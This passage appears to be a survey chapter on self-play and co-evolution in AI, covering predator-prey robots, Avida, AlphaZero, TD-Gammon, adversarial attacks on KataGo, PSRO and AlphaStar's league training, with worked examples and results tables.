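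The robots improved against opponents they had never met, which is good evidence for robustness across opponents. This also suggests that some of the earlier cycling came from the selection method rather than the chase itself. Adding an obstacle in the middle of the arena made no clear difference to progress, which counts against the idea that a richer environment sustains an arms race.

The robots' behaviour became more complex too, but only until about generation 90,000. Simione and Nolfi measured complexity by how much a robot's forward speed and turning changed from one moment to the next. Robots with more complex behaviour generally performed better, with correlations of 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey across the generations. The measure is crude, because pointless twitching would also raise it. Simione and Nolfi also report that the robots adjusted to their current opponent during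 a match. That would be the kind of adaptation Nolfi and Floreano had predicted, though the experiment didn't isolate what the internal neurons contributed. It also didn't test the robots on any task other than the chase.

### When opponents are also partners

Predators and prey are pure opponents, but many species compete with some of their neighbours and cooperate with others. Computer scientists at Brandeis University compared these arrangements using finite-state machines, simple programs that move between a fixed set of internal states. The machines played games in which they tried to predict each other's output. One machine benefits from being hard to predict in a competitive game, while both benefit from a correct prediction in a cooperative game.

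A machine's size is a poor guide to its complexity, because mutations can add states that never affect its play. The researchers therefore measured complexity from how the machines interacted, and checked that the measure could distinguish useful structure from bloat. Complexity grew faster than random mutation alone would explain under both pure competition and pure cooperation, and it grew considerably more when the machines competed and cooperated at once.

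A likely reason is that machines that only cooperate or only compete can stop improving. Two cooperating machines can settle on outputting the same symbol forever. Two competing machines can cycle, or one can become so unpredictable that the other learns nothing. But a machine with both a partner and an opponent has to be predictable to the partner and unpredictable to the opponent. It might need a long pattern that the partner has learned and the opponent hasn't. Once the opponent learns the pattern, it has to change, but gradually enough for the partner to follow.

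Later work at Brandeis weakened this result. Newer tests, which focus on the genetic material that survives over time, showed that much of the structure from the prediction game could be non-adaptive, meaning that it gave the machines no advantage. Biologists call similar by-products spandrels. Work on a second game with similar features concluded that growth in complexity depended on the task, what the players were made of and the selection method. A new selection method did produce strong growth in adaptive complexity in some set-ups. Mixed interactions may therefore help, but added complexity doesn't necessarily make a machine more capable.

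### Prey that learned to look

A better test is whether the players use their complexity, and whether it helps them do something else. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) examined both in Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs moved around a grid of 251 by 251 cells and had to eat before they could reproduce. They could evolve to use sensors that detected food and other programs up to ten cells ahead. In half the trials, a mutation could also let a program attack others, so predators evolved from the same ancestors as their prey.

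Wagner and colleagues defined intelligence as the share of a program's executed instructions that used data from its sensors. After about 19,500 prey generations, prey that had evolved with predators averaged 9.4%, compared with 5.0% for prey that had evolved without them. Adding barriers to the landscape had no detectable effect. This is a very limited definition of intelligence, because a program that used its sensor data badly would score as highly as one that used it well.

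Only part of the improvement came from steady escalation. For part of the experiment, prey got better at avoiding attacks while their use of sensor data hardly changed. They were trying different patterns of moving and turning that were about equally complex, which Wagner and colleagues call a strategy chase. In 27 of 30 populations with predators, the prey ended up with a way of moving that none of the prey without predators had found. Nolfi and Floreano's robots went back and forth between a few strategies, but these programs had far more options and often found something new.

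Evolving with predators also made the prey better at finding food. When Wagner and colleagues altered the sensors so that the prey could no longer see food, prey that had evolved with predators lost about 10% of their fitness, while prey that had evolved without them lost almost nothing. In new worlds without predators, each population competed for food against the 30 populations from the opposite treatment. Populations that had evolved with predators won a median of 23.5 contests, compared with 7 for those that had not. The populations that had evolved with predators kept their advantage when food grew back at only a quarter of the usual rate.

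Pressure to avoid predators improved the prey's foraging, which looks like transfer to a similar task. Wagner and colleagues think that the prey reused parts of their methods for spotting and fleeing from a predator to spot and approach food. Both tasks involved sensing objects on the same grid and needed much the same skills. The prey had also foraged throughout their evolution, and helping with a familiar task is easier than helping with one they had never faced.

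## Chess, Go and backgammon programs that play themselves

In chess or Go both sides have the same task, so one program can play both, whereas a simulated chase needs two populations because predators and prey have different tasks. The best-known example of a program that plays itself is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to learn from. It began by moving at random, and within 24 hours it could beat a world-champion program in each game.

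### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For each board position, the network gives every legal move a probability, a first guess at how promising the move is. It also estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search, which programmers wrote by hand, then explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried.

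Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move, for either side, it runs a search and records how often the search tried each option. The more often the search tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it.
2. The game ends, and the rules give the result.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer to the actual result.
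4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose that the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search then spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its tries on them. Looking ahead has shown that the second move is better than it seemed. Suppose also that the network estimated the result at 0.2 and its side went on to win. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces the quantity

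(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

In this formula, v is the estimated result, z is the actual result, p is the network's probability for a move, and π is that move's share of the search. The first part comes to 0.64 and the second to 1.10. If the network matched the search exactly, the second part would be 0.75, the lowest value possible with those shares. After many such adjustments, the network alone plays about as well as the network and search previously played together, and the next search starts from better estimates.

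The opponent always matches the learner's level because it is the same network, which avoids the disengagement that stalled some of the simulated predators and prey. The result of a game that either side is equally likely to win gives one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side has a 1% chance of winning gives about 0.08 bits on average.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its practice games with its best version, which was replaced only when a new version won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero always used the latest network, without this check. It had no archive of older opponents, so in principle it could have cycled through strategies without getting stronger, but matches against outside programs showed that it hadn't. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions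 a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 and lost eight.

### Why backgammon worked first

Self-play had its first big success in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, whose network estimated each side's chance of winning. After each move, training shifted the estimate for the old position towards the estimate for the new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. TD-Gammon became a very strong player, and the obvious explanation was the quality of its learning method.

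Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, tested this explanation by leaving out the learning method. Their first champion was a network of about 4,000 adjustable numbers, all set to zero. They repeatedly played the champion against a slightly mutated copy of itself and changed the champion's numbers if the copy won. In the early stages, the copy had to win three games out of four. Although this is a very crude way to learn, over 20,000 generations the champion went from losing all its games to losing about 67% of them against Pubeval, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences.

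Pollack and Blair concluded that much of the credit belonged to self-play and to backgammon itself. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they described learning as a "meta-game" that can have bad equilibria. For example, two copies of a program might draw every game, or keep playing the same kind of game, with no pressure on either to change. Such equilibria are hard to sustain in backgammon, probably because the dice keep pushing the players into unfamiliar positions and every game has a winner.

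Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) that this gave the learning method too little credit. He reported that his own networks from 1992 did much better against Pubeval, and he suspected that the crude method had only learned to add up separate features of a position, without learning how they interact. The two arguments are compatible, since the game may explain why learning didn't stall and the method may explain how strong the players became. Chess and Go have no dice, and Silver and colleagues added random noise to AlphaZero's move probabilities to make sure it explored.

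### A general algorithm with narrow products

AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with the same settings except for the amount of noise. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so self-play produced three specialists. The chess network can't take in a Go position, because its inputs stand for chess pieces on a chessboard and its outputs for chess moves. The generality is in the algorithm, which people designed and which didn't change as the program played.

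Even within one game, a program's skill can be uneven. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, also learned by self-play, and a single KataGo network can handle many board sizes and several sets of rules. But Go programs used to fail at one unusual problem that human experts had analysed in depth. In *Updates and a New Run*, a Jane Street blog post, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says that ordinary self-play makes a program very good at ordinary games, and describes training KataGo on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors.

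Some games have a short general rule that self-play has trouble finding. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Write the heap sizes in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) are lost for the player to move, but heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are won, so one extra object reverses the result. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) recounts an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaZero may become "champions" at such games, able to beat other players, without ever becoming "experts", who play perfectly. The number game from the start also had one rule that answered every opponent, but that rule was easy to find.

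### Weak players that beat KataGo

The Go program KataGo became stronger than the best human players by playing millions of games against itself. If self-play makes programs robust across opponents in any game, it should do so in Go. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed while the attacker played against it, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to later ones. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious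 weakness.

KataGo's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of continuations it explores before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

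The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Go players capture stones by surrounding them, and the attacker induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring. KataGo badly misjudges whether such a group is safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it loses the whole group. KataGo therefore beats professionals but loses to the attacker, which loses to amateurs. Some theorists had expected such rock-paper-scissors loops to be rare at this level of skill.

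People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The attack also worked against other Go programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one training run.

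In the summer of 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo, as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports. But he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin needed those two stones to win by good play, while Pelrine could win by using the blind spot even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In August the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that top programs could still be beaten by deliberately messy, stupid-looking play, as 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) recounts. His claim is anecdotal but consistent with the experiments.

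### Attempts at repair

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started about one in 1,250 of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which its developers had since expanded. Another was an arms race with nine rounds, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design caused the problem. They then trained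 new attackers against each program:

| Repair | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, against an outside attacker | 512 | 81% |
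| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search does help. The 65% in the table falls to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The outside attacker's 81% falls to 4% at 4,096 visits. But KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so all these programs lost at settings where no human could beat them by ordinary play.

The nine-round arms race is the most instructive result on generality. Tseng and colleagues tested every version of KataGo against every attacker, much as biologists test bacteria against phages from other dates. With modest search, each KataGo typically beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and the attackers generally did well against earlier versions of KataGo. These results meet the usual test for escalation. Yet the outside attacker, which had never met the intermediate versions, beat the final KataGo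 after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train it, so an archive of past opponents measures robustness only against the kinds of opponent it contains.

To a human, the different ring attacks are nearly the same, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned a separate answer to each. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, training produces separate answers when there are few situations and the general answer is hard to find. Nine attackers, all from the same lineage, may have been too few for KataGo to learn a general defence. Producing them also took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

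Millions of games of self-play left this large weakness in KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the likely cause because the vision transformer had the weakness too. A program exploits a ring only if it evaluates the ring as weak, and KataGo's opponent in training misjudged rings in the same way KataGo did. Playing against a copy of itself is ideal for a program's steady improvement but bad for finding mistakes that both players make. One possible remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II.

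The problem also appears in other games. *GARIP* (2026) trained programs by self-play at several smaller board games, froze them, and then trained a new opponent against each. In Hex, where players try to connect two sides of the board, the new opponents won 89% to 96% of the time, whichever self-play method had produced the program. But these programs had no tree search and weren't very strong, so their failure is less surprising than KataGo's.

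### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess network might contain only a large collection of rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once", or it might compute what will happen a few moves later, even without tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and studied the network alone, which is still a strong player.

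The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. Each has one best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could look for the third move in those numbers before the first move was played.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position in which the best move no longer worked. They ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal values for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. For most squares this had little effect. For the square where the third move would land, it lowered the probability the network assigned to the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The network was evidently using information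 about a move two turns away.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, greatly lowered the network's rating of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained to read the third move from the network's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

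This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that it does. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one good line, the network often switched to the alternative. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position, so it looks more like a set of related chess techniques than a single general planner.

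The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer chose another, usually a quiet, safe move instead of a sacrifice. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. Giving more weight to threats probably helps in ordinary games, but in these puzzles it overrode a correct calculation.

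Leela's network has part of what it would need to be a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since it represents future moves and seems to weigh alternatives. None of these experiments looked for or found a goal that could diverge from winning at chess. The network's machinery is also specific to chess, with components that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and it has nothing to plan about except chess positions.

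It's also unclear how much of the look-ahead is due to competition. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the recorded searches of an earlier Leela network. Those searches used a hand-written algorithm to work out the consequences of moves, and the network may have learned to look ahead because that was the best way to copy their results. Another team trained a similar network on Stockfish's evaluations, without self-play, and it plays about as well. If that network also looks ahead, which nobody has shown, then look-ahead doesn't require an arms race.

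### From board games to the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, believes this kind of learning can go much further. In early 2026 he launched Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Three of the researchers who have joined Silver worked with him on DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners", because it is betting against systems that learn mainly from human text.

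AlphaZero is the best argument that self-play can produce general ability. Without seeing a human game, it discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings, and it beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. A system that learns from its own experience can rediscover what people know and then go past it, which may be harder for a system that imitates people. The same algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go, so it might work for many other things.

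The objection is that the world lacks the exact rules and clear scores of a board game. AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could simulate a line of play exactly in a fraction of a second, and every game ended with an indisputable score. Someone who wants a program to run a hospital or a company can't let it fail a million times, and would have trouble defining success. Kahn notes that in reinforcement learning, the person training the system decides what to reward.

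Missing rules may be a smaller problem than a missing score. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using supplied rules in its search. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, but it still needed the score. Some other tasks have a score, such as writing a proof that a computer can check, and self-play or something like it may work well for them. In fraud detection the score is late and incomplete, because a bank learns about many thefts only when customers complain and never learns about some others. A bank could have its detector play against a simulated thief, but the thief could use only the tricks that the simulation allows.

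## StarCraft II and training against a league of opponents

Unlike fraud detection, StarCraft II has a clear score, but plain self-play can easily go wrong in it. In this real-time video game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, and each step offers about 10²⁶ possible choices.

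Players often have to commit to a plan before they know what their opponent is building. In a simplified version of the game, a player can attack at once with a few cheap units, invest in the economy and attack later with a bigger army, or build early defences. The early attacker usually beats the investor, who has no army yet. The investor beats the defender, who has spent money on defences that nobody attacked, and the defender beats the early attacker. A program that trains only against its latest version may learn to defend, then to invest, then to attack early, losing each skill as it learns the next.

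*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar in a league to avoid such cycles. A league is a population of agents that train together, some of them only to find weaknesses in others. The idea grew out of earlier work on why self-play falls into cycles.

### Strength and cycles

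Most games are partly a test of strength and partly cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game are the sum of a strength part and a cyclic part. In the strength part, every player v has a rating f(v), and v beats w by f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses add up to zero.

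Suppose that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A and C draw. A player's rating is the average of its row in the table of results, counting a draw against itself:

| | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |

If only strength mattered, A would beat B by 1/3, B would beat C by 1/3, and A would beat C by 2/3. Subtracting these differences from the actual results leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2/3 instead of 1.

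A cyclic part doesn't always mean training will go in circles. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 play each other in Ann and Ben's number game, and a win counts as 1, their ratings are −2/3, 0 and 2/3, so 3 should beat 1 by 4/3. But a win can't count for more than 1, so the split leaves a cycle of size 1/3, even though the higher number always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game monotonic if ratings determine who wins, though not necessarily by how much, and self-play works well in such games.

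The ratings also depend on which players are in the table. If a second copy of B joins, A's average rises to 1/2 and C's falls to −1/2, although nobody plays differently. A rating therefore measures strength only against a particular set of opponents.

### Fictitious play

The simplest remedy is to train each new version against all the earlier ones, as Nolfi and Floreano did with their archive of robots. Game theorists have studied a version of this since 1951 under the name of fictitious play:

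1. Put any strategy in the archive.
2. Find the strategy that does best on average against the whole archive, with every past version counting equally.
3. Add it to the archive and go back to step 2.

Suppose the archive in rock-paper-scissors starts with one rock, so the best response is paper. Against one rock and one paper, the best response is paper again, which wins once and draws once. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner changes its move whenever there is a tie, the archive holds one rock, two papers and three scissors when it reaches six moves. At fifteen moves it holds four rocks, five papers and six scissors, and the shares keep approaching a third each.

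In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all past versions in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium, but the newest version may not. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each new version plays only one move, so an opponent who knows that move can beat it every time. Using the mixture would require keeping every past version and picking one at random, or training one network to imitate the mixture.

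### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives a hopeless early version as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more flexible method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network. The method works like this:

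1. Give each side one policy, which may just move at random.
2. Play every policy against every policy on the other side, and put the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game, and work out a mixture of policies for each side, such as an equilibrium.
4. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Its opponents come at random from the other side's mixture, and they don't change while it learns.
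5. Add the new policies and go back to step 2.

If both sides start with rock, the first new policy is paper. When the table contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. Once the table contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that on average, so the process stops.

Other choices in step 3 give older methods. If the mixture contains only the newest policy, each side answers the other's last move, as Ann and Ben did. If it gives all policies equal weight, the result is fictitious play. Researchers in co-evolution had independently arrived at similar ideas. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, describe a "Nash memory" from 2003 that stored an equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far.

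In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures eventually finds an equilibrium of the whole game, provided that step 4 keeps finding better responses where they exist, but this may take a very long time. Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case, because the method had to discover every strategy before it could stop, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that some games need exponentially many rounds. Filling the table also takes a lot of computation. With 100 policies on each side, it has 10,000 cells, each of which requires many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of computation and looks for a way to avoid them, while *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to reduce the data needed for training.

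Policies outside the equilibrium mixture drop out of training, so a new policy may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a small minimum probability of being chosen as the opponent. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) also points out that the guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, and fraud is only roughly zero-sum.

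The biggest gap between theory and practice is in step 4. Nobody can compute the best possible response in a large game, so researchers train an opponent with the compute they have. If that opponent fails to win, Bighashdel and colleagues call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, which means only that nobody with those resources found a way to win. KataGo would have looked unbeatable by this standard until someone trained an attacker against it.

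### One generalist or many specialists

A mostly cyclic game may have no best player. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed comparing whole populations, each represented by its best mixture of members against the other. They also changed step 4 of PSRO so that an agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with. This training builds on agents' strengths without correcting their weaknesses, so the population spreads into different specialties.

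One test of training populations of specialists used Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. The split 5-5-0 beats 2-3-5, which beats 6-0-4, which beats 5-5-0. With the same number of training runs, the populations of specialists beat those from ordinary PSRO and from fictitious play, and all three did much better than the final agent from self-play.

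When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, however, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto. In a second, similar game it still came last, but by a smaller margin. Self-play therefore does worse partly because people discard the old agents, which may be individually no worse than the new ones. Similarly, bacterial populations under fluctuating selection held many defences, though each cell had only a few.

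### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar started by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. After this training, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. Without such a start, many useful strategies are very hard to find. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so trial and error teaches it to avoid them. In later training, agents received a penalty for straying from human play, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a plan from a human game.

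The league then ran for 44 days with twelve agents in training. They regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as fixed opponents, and by the end there were almost 900 players. The agents had different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the intended product. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
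- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league. It then went back to the network that imitated people and started again.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. They trained against all past players, and had a 25% chance of starting again each time they added a copy.

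An exploiter only needed a strategy that beat its targets, even if other players could easily beat it.

Fictitious play would have given each of 900 past players about 0.1% of a main agent's games. An agent could then lose every game to one clever exploiter and hardly notice the difference in its average. Vinyals and colleagues instead weighted each opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating it and p sets how strongly the hardest opponents dominate. Main exploiters, and main agents that were struggling, used the weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same level. For three imaginary opponents and p = 2, the shares come out like this:

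| Agent's chance of winning | Equal weights | Hardest first | Similar level first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The first weighting pushes an agent to beat every opponent, not just do well on average. The second avoids the disengagement that stopped some simulated predators and prey from learning.

### How well it played

Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It had a limited camera view, like a human player, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI had previously reached the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

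The final version played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents didn't know they were playing it. They had no chance to study it and look for a blind spot, as Pelrine had with KataGo, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure whether it could be exploited this way. A good record against unprepared opponents can hide weaknesses. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2 that trained mostly against its latest version, beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents, yet human players found exploits in it.

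Evidence from the league's training is more encouraging. The main exploiters trained only against the main agents, yet became less successful over time. The main agents also improved steadily against agents outside the league that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, such as attacking early with flying units. This is evidence of robustness across opponents. But these outside agents came from the same human data and the same kind of network as the league's players, and the nine-round arms race with KataGo suggests that an attacker with different origins can be much more dangerous.

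Vinyals and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss players, counting only those in which each win had a probability of at least 70%. They found about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### What the league contributed

To measure what each part of the training added, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map, with Protoss on both sides. They used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. A program that does nothing has a rating of 0, and the strongest of the game's built-in opponents that they tested has 603. They also compared whole leagues by the population measure from Balduzzi and colleagues:

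| League | Rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter clearly helped. The ratings may exaggerate the benefit a little, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and leagues with exploiters had practised against similar players.

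A second comparison varied only how main agents chose their opponents:

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play nearly matched the best rating, but on average over training it lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Fictitious play forgot much less but learned much more slowly, because it wasted games on opponents it could already beat. The mixture combined self-play's faster learning with fictitious play's resistance to forgetting.

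Human data mattered far more than any of this. An agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149, while the easiest built-in opponent was rated 418. Starting from the imitation network raised the agent's rating to 1,020, and adding the penalty for departing from human play and the extra rewards for following it raised the rating to 1,540. AlphaZero needed no human games, but in StarCraft the arms race produced almost nothing by itself within the length of these experiments. When it started from human data, it improved on skills that people had already worked out.

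Removing the limit on how fast the agents could act lowered their rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents refined their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, being able to win easily through speed kept them from developing broader skill.

### The spinning top

AlphaZero became superhuman without a league, so cycles must have been less of an obstacle in chess and Go. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed a general explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They describe a game's strategies as forming a shape, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the number of strategies there that beat each other in cycles. They think games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with a wide middle and narrow ends. Average players have many styles that counter one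 another, but the best players differ less in style, and there are few ways to lose to everyone.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of this mathematically, by constructing strange strategies that form enormous cycles in long games. Suppose two players can use their opening moves to tell each other a number from 1 to 4 while the game is still undecided. They have agreed that 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 4, and the player with the losing number then loses on purpose. The four strategies, one for each number, form a cycle. In Go, players can fill their own halves of the board in any order and so send about 1,000 bits each, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The same construction gives a cycle of 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe.

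No sensible person would play like this. The proof also doesn't establish that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies, which remains a hypothesis. Theory gives it some support in games like chess and Go, which have no luck or hidden information. A perfect player of such a game can't lose a two-game match in which the players swap sides, so at least one strategy is unbeatable. But this doesn't show how common cycles are just below perfection, at the level where real programs play.

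Czarnecki and colleagues tested the shape on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board, and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far each looked ahead and making some try to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. They then found the equilibrium mixture, grouped the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players. If a game had strong versions of rock, paper and scissors that beat all the weak versions, the strong three would form the first cluster and the weak three the second.

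In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength. Colonel Blotto didn't fit the pattern, because stronger play there requires mixing more and more strategies. The tests are suggestive, but the boards were tiny, and search programs that differ only in depth and random choices may vary less in style than people or trained networks.

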